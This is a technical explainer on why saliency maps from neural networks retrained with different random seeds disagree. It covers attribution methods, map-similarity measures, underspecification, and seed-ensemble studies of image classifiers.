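# Divergent saliency maps from neural networks retrained with different random seeds

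## Saliency maps, random seeds and how two maps are compared

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a single prediction by a neural network. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the fields of a loan application. Engineers, doctors and auditors use these maps to check what a network relies on, and they usually assume the map reflects something stable that the network learned from its data.

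Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained a sentiment classifier, a network that labels a text as positive or negative, twice with the same settings except for the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The saliency maps in their example show attention weights, which the network computes for every word and uses to average its representations of the words before it predicts. Both networks labelled the example text correctly and with high confidence, but the words with the most weight in one were completely different from those in the other. A reader who saw only one map would infer a reason for the label that the other map does not support.

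The two maps may differ because the networks use different words, or because the scores are a poor guide to either network. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the scores are computed, what the seed changed, and how much two maps must differ for the difference to be meaningful.

### How attribution methods compute a map

An attribution method computes a saliency map from a trained network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* why there are many such methods. The prediction is one number, but the map has as many unknowns as the input has parts, so infinitely many maps add up to the same prediction. Each method adds its own conditions to select one map.

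The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel and kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels. A large value means the class score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel. The computation needs one backward pass.

Gradients can miss an input that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral reference input x′ (a black image, say) and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

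$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the one-input network with reference 0, the score at x = 2 is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the reference. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough.

Gradients also fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by adding random noise to the image many times, computing a gradient map for each noisy copy and taking the mean. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's value range worked best, and the researchers saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because nobody has a correct map to compare with.

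SHAP scores are based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's score as its average effect on the prediction when it joins a subset of the other features, over all such subsets. Features outside the subset take typical values from background data. With 16 features, there are 32,768 subsets to consider for each one, so practical versions approximate the scores. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted regression to a sample of subsets, while Deep SHAP passes approximate Shapley values backwards through the network's layers.

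LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also removes parts of the input. It removes random selections of words or image patches, records the output for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores for the words or patches.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, whose layers keep the spatial layout of an image. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, sums them and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network, so it can show little fine-grained disagreement between two networks.

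Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a network's output score backwards through its layers. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which each unit's share goes to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. The paper defines the method as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. Several rules satisfy these constraints, and they can give different maps for the same network.

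### Noise from the method itself

For a fixed network, the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation are deterministic. Once the user has chosen the reference input or the propagation rule, a second run returns the same map, apart from rounding differences. Deep SHAP is also deterministic if its reference values stay fixed. SmoothGrad, LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so they can return different maps for the same network.

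Researchers disagree about how much this matters for LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant samples little weight. In reply, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. The noise can be drastic for SHAP. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same trained network for the same refused loan. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

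This noise does not come from training, but with only one map per network it looks like an effect of retraining. Hwang and colleagues therefore use one seed for training and another for the explanation, and vary them separately. This separation is incomplete for Kernel SHAP, because its seed setting does not control all of the internal randomness when it samples subsets.

### What a seed changes

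The seed initializes a pseudorandom number generator. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) lists what training typically draws from it: the starting weights, the choice of training examples for each small batch, and the units that dropout switches off at each step. A network that starts with different weights and sees its examples in a different order generally ends up with different final weights, even on identical data.

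Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on a specific task, so less varies with the seed than in training from scratch. Most weights begin at the same values in every run, and usually only the new final layers start from random weights, though batch order and dropout still vary. Bethard notes that pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa are still quite sensitive to the seed.

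Using the same seed does not guarantee the same network either. TensorFlow has a history of giving different results from identical seeds, especially on graphics processors. Part of the difference between two runs may therefore come from hardware effects that the seed does not control.

### When two networks count as the same

People can mean very different things when they call two retrained networks "the same model", but often they mean that the networks have equal accuracy. This is a weak condition, because two networks that each classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly may fail on different images and could disagree on as many as 200.

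Label agreement means that both networks predict the same label for a single input, such as an X-ray or a review, even if one gives that label a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.99. The two sentiment classifiers agreed in this sense, and both were confident.

Functional equivalence is a far stronger condition. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if their weights differ. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its bias and all its incoming weights while halving all its outgoing weights leaves the network's function exactly the same. Training may arrive at either set of weights, depending on where it started.

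From this they derive implementation invariance, the requirement that an attribution method give functionally equivalent networks identical maps. Input gradients and Integrated Gradients meet it because derivatives depend only on the function the network computes. LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the network's outputs, so they meet it up to sampling noise. Grad-CAM depends on an internal layer, and its definition doesn't guarantee invariance. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates the requirement in general. However, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that in ReLU networks without bias terms, one common propagation rule reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input, which meets the requirement.

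Implementation invariance does not require two networks to have the same saliency map just because they predict the same labels. Suppose one network outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂, and both predict "positive" when the output is above 0.5. If the two cues always occur together in the data, the networks agree on every example and have the same accuracy. The gradient map of the first is (1, 0) and that of the second is (0, 1), and each map is correct for its network. The networks would disagree on the input (1, 0), but the data do not contain it. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that training and testing give no basis for choosing between the networks. Different maps for the same label therefore do not prove that the attribution method is wrong.

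### Measuring how alike two maps are

Most retraining experiments boil the comparison of two maps down to a single number. Take two networks and one input with five features.

| Feature | Map A | Rank in A | Map B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.12 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.08 | 4 |

Spearman rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares their order. With n features and no ties it is

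$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. In the example the squared differences sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-scored features. The top two are features 1 and 2 in map A and features 2 and 3 in map B, so the maps share one of two features, an overlap of 0.5. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set, here 1/3. Many papers report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus this. The overlap depends heavily on k. At k = 3 the two sets are identical and the overlap is 1, although the two maps put different features first.

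The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from image processing. It compares two images window by window on their means μ, variances σ² and covariance, and then averages over the windows:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + c_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. If we treat the five scores as one window and ignore the constants, SSIM is 0.23. The same pair of maps scores from 0.23 to 1, depending on the measure.

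The comparison also depends on whether signs are kept. Many attribution methods give negative scores to parts of the input that count against the label, and researchers often take absolute values before comparing maps. If features 2 and 3 in map B had scores of −0.45 and −0.30, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.6 with absolute values but 0 with the signs kept.

### Why a raw score needs a similarity baseline

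The Jaccard overlap of 0.33 in the example shows no more agreement than chance, since two random selections of two features out of five have an average overlap of 0.30. Even the perfect match at k = 3 would occur by chance one time in ten. These scores need to be compared with the similarity baseline, which is the map similarity expected without any real agreement.

Similarity above chance is often weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing, because the input itself shapes the map. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by replacing the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, from the output layer downwards, and comparing the maps before and after. For Integrated Gradients on the Inception v3 network, the signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*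 (2021) reports a similar collapse after randomising the last layer alone. But in Adebayo and colleagues' test, the correlation of absolute values and SSIM both stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the picture. This is partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the reference, so with a black reference, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues count among the methods that do respond to randomisation, still had some of the highest SSIM values in the comparison. An SSIM of 0.8 between two retrained networks would be weak evidence of shared learning if a trained and an untrained network score nearly as high.

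Other baselines suit other data. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in roughly the same place, so maps for two different patients may correlate. Two networks therefore agree about a particular patient only to the extent that their maps for that patient correlate more strongly than maps for different patients. For ranked lists of data fields, Hwang and colleagues simulate pairs of rankings by randomly distorting one common order, then count how often real pairs differ by more than the simulated ones. They chose the amount of distortion to resemble the variation they had observed, so their baseline helps identify unusually large disagreement but does not model chance.

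Comparisons that use LIME, SmoothGrad or Kernel SHAP also need an upper limit, which is the similarity between two maps of the same network. If that similarity is only 0.7, a similarity of 0.7 between the maps of two retrained networks is not evidence that the seed changed anything.

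## Why equally accurate networks can rely on different inputs

### Two pixels that always match

Suppose two pixels have the same value x in every image, and a linear model has to output x. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Because both pixels equal x, its output on these images is (w₁ + w₂)x, which is correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8), and (3, −2) all satisfy this condition. The data give one equation for two unknowns, so more images of the same kind cannot determine the weights.

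Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in small steps that reduce the error. If the error L is half the average squared difference between output and target, its derivatives with respect to the two weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (w_1 + w_2 - 1)\,E[x^2]$$

where E[x²] is the average of x² over the images. The derivatives are equal, so both weights move by the same amount at every step and w₁ − w₂ never changes. Take E[x²] = 1 and a step size of 0.25. Weights that start at (0.6, −0.2) move to (0.75, −0.05), then to (0.825, 0.025), and approach (0.9, 0.1). The order of the images has no effect on the end point, because each image moves both weights equally. Only the starting weights matter.

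| | Starting weights | Final weights | Output when both pixels are 1 | Output when only the first pixel is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0.6, −0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Network B | (−0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 0.2 |

The input gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so the two saliency maps are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Integrated Gradients with a black reference image gives the same scores when both pixels are 1. The networks have identical outputs for every image in the data, but their maps rank the pixels in opposite orders.

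Each map correctly describes its own network. If someone lights only the first pixel, which never happens in the data, network A outputs 0.9 and network B outputs 0.2. In both maps, the two pixels' scores add up to 1. The data determine this total, but how each network divides it between the pixels depends on its starting weights.

Engineers often add a penalty on squared weights to keep them small. With the extra term (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), the error has a single minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ). For λ = 0.01 both weights are 0.4975 at the minimum, so training that runs long enough ends very close to (0.5, 0.5) wherever it starts. However, the prediction error shrinks at a rate of 2 + λ, while the gap between the weights shrinks at a rate of λ, about 200 times more slowly. When the prediction error has fallen to one per cent of its initial value, about 98 per cent of the gap remains. A run that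 stops once accuracy levels off therefore keeps most of the gap that its seed created.

### Underspecification

The two-pixel model is a small example of underspecification, a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) describe across machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A pipeline, the full procedure that trains and validates a predictor, is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. Testing does not expose the differences between them because the test data usually follow the same distribution as the training data. In the two-pixel example, the test set would also contain only images with matching pixels, so both networks would get a perfect score.

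Equally accurate networks can differ for the same reason that different epidemic models can fit the same early case counts. A standard epidemic model has two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection D. The number of infected people at first grows roughly in proportion to exp((β − 1/D)t), because almost everyone is still susceptible. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but not β and D separately. Growth of 0.2 per day could come from β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days, or from β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days. With the first pair, the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5 per cent. When a fitting procedure uses only the early counts, the pair it returns depends on its starting values.

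Many genetic variants are near-duplicates of each other in the data, much like the two matching pixels, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different arbitrary choice among the near-duplicates. They performed about equally well on people with the same ancestry as the training group, but their performance varied more on people with other ancestry, among whom the same variants do not always occur together.

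Underspecification differs from a structural mismatch between the training data and the conditions where people use the network. With such a mismatch, if a misleading cue predicts the training labels better than the real one does, every well-trained network will use it, whatever the seed. Saliency maps from several runs may then agree closely and all highlight the wrong cue. An underspecified pipeline may instead return a network that uses the misleading cue on one run and one that ignores it on the next.

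### Stress tests on retrained networks

To find out whether real pipelines are underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same architecture many times and ran stress tests, which use inputs that are missing or underrepresented in ordinary test data. If the networks score alike on the ordinary test but differently on a stress test, the ordinary test could not distinguish between them.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, were trained with different seeds. Their accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test of everyday photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Thirty copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the ordinary test but 1.9 points on photographs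 with altered contrast. But on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.2 points. Where the networks differ depends on which aspects of their behaviour the training data did not determine.

Ten classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test images. Ten classifiers for skin conditions likewise varied more on some individual skin types than on the full test set, though some of the extra variation is due to chance because each skin type has fewer images. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary by members of the team, describes both medical pipelines as research precursors that had been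 validated only on random held-out data. Products that pass stricter testing may vary less.

For text, the researchers pretrained the language model BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each version with 20 more, producing 100 networks for each task. The stress tests measured how strongly the networks linked occupations to gender, for example when working out whom a pronoun refers to. Networks with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test differed in how much they used this association.

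These tests compare outputs on unusual inputs and do not examine saliency maps. But networks that respond differently to pixelation compute different functions, so their maps may differ even for an ordinary photograph that both label correctly.

### Why training stops at some of the evidence

Photographs often contain several parts that are each enough to determine the label. A car, for example, can usually be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows alone. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) calls such data multi-view and explains theoretically why a network that could learn to use all of these parts typically learns only some of them.

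"Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning" describes an example with two classes and two features for each. Both features of the correct class are present in 80 per cent of the examples, only the first in 10 per cent, and only the second in the other 10 per cent. A network trained from random weights soon learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90 per cent of the examples correctly: all of those with both features and half of those with only one. Once the network classifies an example with a large margin, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so it no longer pushes the network to learn the other feature. The network then fits the last 10 per cent by memorising noise in those examples. It ends with 100 per cent accuracy on the training data and 90 per cent on new data. In each run, the network is equally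 likely to learn either feature of a class.

The linear two-pixel model does not behave this way, because its two weights always grow together. The difference comes from the activation function. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed ReLU whose output, for small inputs, grows as a power of the input (the fourth power in their main example). A two-pixel version of this outputs (z₁x₁)⁴ + (z₂x₂)⁴, where each pixel is either 0 or 1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the cube of that weight, so the larger weight grows much faster. Gradient descent with small steps preserves 1/z₁² − 1/z₂² instead of z₁ − z₂. If the weights start at 0.11 and 0.10, the first pixel ends up contributing 0.997 of the output and the second 0.003. Swapping the starting weights swaps these contributions.

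The remedies for the linear model fail here. Smaller starting weights shrink the final gap in the linear model because they shrink the initial one, but here they make the outcome more lopsided. A penalty on squared weights does not help either. Using one pixel gives z₁² + z₂² = 1, while an equal split gives 1.41, so the penalty favours using a single pixel but does not determine which one. Allen-Zhu and Li note that their result still holds with such a penalty if it is not too strong. They also note that in convex problems, such as the linear model, the penalty leaves a unique minimum, so the seed stops mattering.

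Their theorem covers a two-layer convolutional network with many classes and two features per class. If a fraction μ of the examples contain only one strong feature, a single trained network misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new examples, or about half of the single-feature ones. For nearly every class, it learns only one of the two features, and which one depends on the random starting weights. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several independently trained networks, misclassifies at most 0.001μ of new examples, because its members have together learned all the features. Even if one feature is consistently stronger in the data, some starting weights will still lead the network to learn the weaker one first. The theorem assumes that the features are orthogonal, but real features such as headlights and wheels may not be.

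Results from real networks fit this account. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The copies had a mean accuracy of 76.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but averaging their outputs to form an ensemble raised accuracy to 81.1 per cent. Networks that had all learned the same features would gain much less from averaging. The researchers also used knowledge distillation, training networks to match the ensemble's output probabilities instead of the true labels. These probabilities contain information about features that a plain label omits, such as when the ensemble rates an image mostly car and slightly cat. Ten distilled networks had a mean accuracy of 78.9 per cent, and combining them added only 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the original ten, as expected if distillation had taught each network more of the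 features.

Another experiment tested whether the evidence is redundant by training new networks on only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. For one ResNet, single-network accuracy fell from 78.5 to 74.9 per cent, while ensemble accuracy fell only from 81.8 to 81.7. Much of the information in the discarded channels was therefore available elsewhere.

All of this is indirect evidence about which features each network uses. The most direct evidence is a set of heatmaps of car images for ten separately trained ResNet-34 networks, which highlight different parts of the car for different networks. These heatmaps illustrate the theory with a few examples but do not measure how often the networks differ. The accuracy results may also reflect other differences between networks, since averaging can correct errors unrelated to headlights or wheels.

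### Differences inside the network that need not reach the map

Recent theory shows that the seed can also change how a network stores a feature without changing which features it uses. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) considers eight ReLU neurons that start with identical contributions to the output. The only thing that varies is the balance between each neuron's input and output weights, which can be changed by rescaling them without affecting the network's function. If all eight neurons have the same balance, they share the learned feature equally. If one neuron's output weight is very large relative to its input weights and the other seven have the opposite imbalance, that neuron learns the whole feature and the others' contributions vanish.

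Both networks converge to the same prediction function, so input gradients and Integrated Gradients give them identical maps in the limit, even though their individual neurons are very different. Wang's proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a single target feature. The experiments also cover two competing features, and there the scale of the starting weights changes which neuron learns which feature.

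*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) contains a similar result for attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention weights in language models. In a simplified network with three heads and very small random starting weights, one head takes the lead in learning each feature, and the starting weights determine which one. So if a feature appears in head 1 after one run and in head 3 after another, that is not evidence that the two networks rely on different input words.

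Apparent features can also change because of the tool used to find them. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to split a larger network's internal activity into interpretable features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two of them can find different features in the same layer of the same language model when only their own seeds differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds that features that rarely reappear across seeds still tend to lie in the same low-dimensional part of the network's activity, much as the two pixel weights change while their sum stays at 1.

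Large language models may also be less sensitive to the seed than the image results suggest. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares language models of five sizes, each pretrained with ten seeds, on later tasks, internal representations and the course of training. Training was largely stable, with some exceptions. Stable task scores are compatible with underspecification, because networks that score alike can still rely on different inputs. Similar internal representations are better evidence that the runs learned similar things, although the networks could still weight individual words differently.

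### Does more data remove the disagreement?

According to a 2026 argument, networks of the same type should converge on the same explanation as data accumulate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores on 24 datasets for 93,510 pairs of models that predicted the same labels. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the pairs. Scores mostly agreed between models of the same type, and most of the disagreement was between different types, such as decision trees and linear models.

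The theoretical argument is that, with enough data, two tree-based models approach the same best prediction function. SHAP scores depend only on that function and the distribution of the inputs, so they must converge too.

The two-pixel model is a counterexample to the second step. Networks A and B both match the best function exactly on the data, however many images there are. For a linear model, Thackshanaramana gives the SHAP score of a feature as its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If each pixel is 1 in half of the images, the scores for an image with both pixels lit are (0.45, 0.05) for network A and (0.10, 0.40) for network B. The argument fails because SHAP also evaluates the model on mixed inputs, where one pixel comes from the image and the other from background data. The training data never include these inputs, so matching the best function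 on the data does not determine the networks' outputs on them. The SHAP scores would converge if the data covered every combination of feature values, but real datasets with strongly correlated features do not.

The experiment also leaves the question open for retrained neural networks. Models of the same type had a rank correlation of exactly 1, but the test eliminated training variance, which is what a new seed introduces. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theorem does not cover some of the variation between neural networks of the same type.

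### What these accounts predict about saliency maps

The random seed should matter most when the input contains redundant evidence. If a photograph of a car shows its headlights, wheels and windows, two networks can agree on the label and highlight different parts. If only the wheels are visible, a network that never learned to recognize wheels should often get the label wrong, so the networks that still agree on "car" should also highlight the wheels. Most experiments compare maps only where the labels match, so they include many of the cases in which redundancy allows the maps to differ.

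Maps should also agree better on groups of redundant inputs than on single inputs. In the linear two-pixel model, the pair's total score is the same in every well-trained network, while the individual scores depend on the starting weights. Similarly, the total score of several near-synonyms in a text may be stable when the score of each word is not. Redundant inputs have to be grouped together for this to work, and a coarse grid over an image will not always put both headlights in the same cell. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a different remedy by fixing the list of concepts and the reference point for all training runs and computing every attribution in terms of them. That makes the scores comparable, but two runs could still give the same concept different weights.

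If one cue is much easier to learn than the others, most seeds should lead to the same map. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) describes gradient starvation, in which learning one predictive feature inhibits the learning of another. When the easy cue is spurious, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray, every run may learn it first and then learn little about the disease. Stable maps would then show that the networks use the same cue, but not whether it is a good one.

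Starting weights should often matter more than data order, because data order has no effect in the two-pixel model. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested the sources of randomness separately. For each of five datasets and several batch sizes, they trained 100 networks that differed only in starting weights, 100 only in data order, 100 only in dropout, and 100 in all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, between 0.1 and 3 percentage points, and measured how much each pair's top-scored features overlapped on inputs that both networks assigned to the same class. They scored the features with input gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and a method that covers parts of the input.

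On the three datasets of numerical features, different starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap, as the simple model predicts. On the two image datasets, overlap varied much less between sources of randomness. One possible reason is that a small lead can become nearly total in a nonlinear network, as in the fourth-power example, so early differences in data order or dropout may also affect which inputs the network relies on. Apicella and colleagues also found that settings with more near-best networks did not necessarily have lower map overlap, so measuring overlap requires comparing the maps themselves.

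Fine-tuned networks should differ less than networks trained from scratch, because most of their weights start at the same values and may already favour the same features, but some differences remained in the stress tests on medical images. Networks distilled from the same ensemble should also have more similar saliency maps than networks trained on plain labels, because distilled networks appear to learn more of the available features.

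If two maps differ because the networks rely on different evidence, covering the headlights should lower the car score more in the network whose map highlights them. If covering them has the same effect on both networks, the difference between the maps probably comes from the attribution method. This test is harder to interpret when evidence is redundant. If a network has learned both headlights and wheels, its score may barely change when either is covered alone, so researchers also need to cover the parts together. They also need to keep in mind that a photograph with large grey patches is an unusual input, on which equally accurate networks may behave differently.

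## Image classifiers trained thirty times

Training the same image classifier many times with different random seeds should show how much its saliency maps depend on the seed. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) did this with ensembles of 30 networks in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. For each attribution method, they compared the features shared by an image's 30 maps with the variation among them.

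The researchers were interested in saliency maps as a research tool. A team might train a network to predict from a tissue slide how a patient will respond to treatment, then study the maps to find out which features of the tissue matter. The network is only a means of studying the disease. Anything the random seed adds to a map reflects one training run and could lead the team to pursue the wrong feature.

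### The thirty networks

Woerl and colleagues used VGG19, a plain stack of 19 layers, and ResNet18 and ResNet101, which have 18 and 101 layers with shortcut connections around some of them. They trained these networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on 128-by-128-pixel images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that includes churches, parachutes and golf balls. They chose Imagenette to limit the computation, since they ran all the experiments on a single desktop computer.

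The networks in each ensemble had the same architecture, data and training settings, and differed only in their starting weights and the random choices made during training. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette had validation accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one over another. The researchers' averages include validation images that the networks labelled differently. This probably matters little, because the researchers found no correlation between the quality of the predictions and the stability of the maps.

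For input gradients, they differentiated the logit, which is a class's score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the probability p of class i is

$$\nabla p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

where z is the logit. If p_i is close to 0, the factor in front makes the whole expression vanish. If p_i is close to 1, the sum is almost equal to ∇z_i and the bracket vanishes. A very confident network would therefore produce a nearly blank map.

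### What the signal-to-noise ratio means for two networks

For one image and one attribution method, let μ be the pixel-by-pixel average of the 30 maps and σ the standard deviation at each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$r = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. For input gradients, r averaged between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the architecture and the dataset. At 0.59 the noise is 70 per cent larger than the signal.

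In practice, people usually have one network, or perhaps two, so it helps to translate the ratio into the similarity between two maps. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two maps' scores, divided by the product of the maps' lengths. It is 1 for proportional maps and 0 on average for unrelated ones whose scores are centred on zero. Write each network's map as μ plus a deviation that averages to zero and is independent between networks. In the product of two maps the deviations cancel on average, which leaves ‖μ‖². The average squared length of a single map is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². The expected cosine similarity is therefore about

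$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2} = \frac{r^2}{1+r^2}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 gives a cosine similarity of 0.26, a ratio of 1 gives 0.5, and a ratio of 2.36 gives 0.85.

The measured ratios are slightly too high because the average of 30 maps still contains some noise. If the maps had nothing in common and their scores were centred on zero, r would still be about 1/√30, or 0.18. Correcting for this lowers the predicted similarity from 0.26 to 0.24 for a ratio of 0.59, and from 0.06 to 0.03 for the lowest ratio in the study, 0.25 for SHAP.

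*Great Minds Think Alike* (Wang, Siskind and Wang, 2024) measured the cosine similarity of input gradients directly, with up to 100 networks of each design. Its analysis contains the same relationship, except that it first scales every gradient to length 1, so the average similarity between two networks is the squared length of the average gradient. In one group of convolutional networks with different starting weights, the mean similarity was 0.075, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.29. That is lower than any input-gradient ratio in the 30-network study, though the networks and training settings differed.

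A similarity of 0.075 is small but well above chance. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Untrained networks also averaged about zero in Wang and colleagues' tests. The trained networks had learned something in common, but it made up only a small part of each network's gradient.

### Results by attribution method

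The other methods included DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. Woerl and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM from both the top convolutional layer and an intermediate one. The last column of the table gives the expected cosine similarity calculated from the ResNet18 ratio on Imagenette, without the small correction for 30 networks.

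| Attribution method | Ratio on CIFAR10, three architectures | Ratio on Imagenette, three architectures | Ratio for ResNet18 on Imagenette | Expected cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25–0.37 | 0.33–0.42 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.44–0.56 | 0.44–0.59 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45–0.63 | 0.59–0.98 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63–0.88 | 0.47–0.72 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
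| Integrated Gradients | 0.61–0.74 | 0.58–0.73 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.61–0.83 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61–1.11 | 0.75–1.25 | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82–1.59 | 1.37–3.17 | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1. SHAP had the lowest ratios for every architecture and dataset, despite its grounding in game theory. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are slow, so their ratios come from only some of the validation images, and from just 50 for SmoothGrad and LIME.

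A higher ratio does not make a method better. An edge detector that ignored the network would give the same map 30 times, and its ratio would be infinite. If the 30 networks use different features, an accurate method should give 30 different maps. Woerl and colleagues suggest this may explain SHAP's low ratios, since a method that identifies the exact features a network uses would also pick up more of the effect of the network's starting weights.

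Sampling noise in LIME, SmoothGrad and some versions of SHAP may also lower their ratios. The study did not compare repeated runs of a method on the same network, so agreement between networks for these methods may be higher than the table shows.

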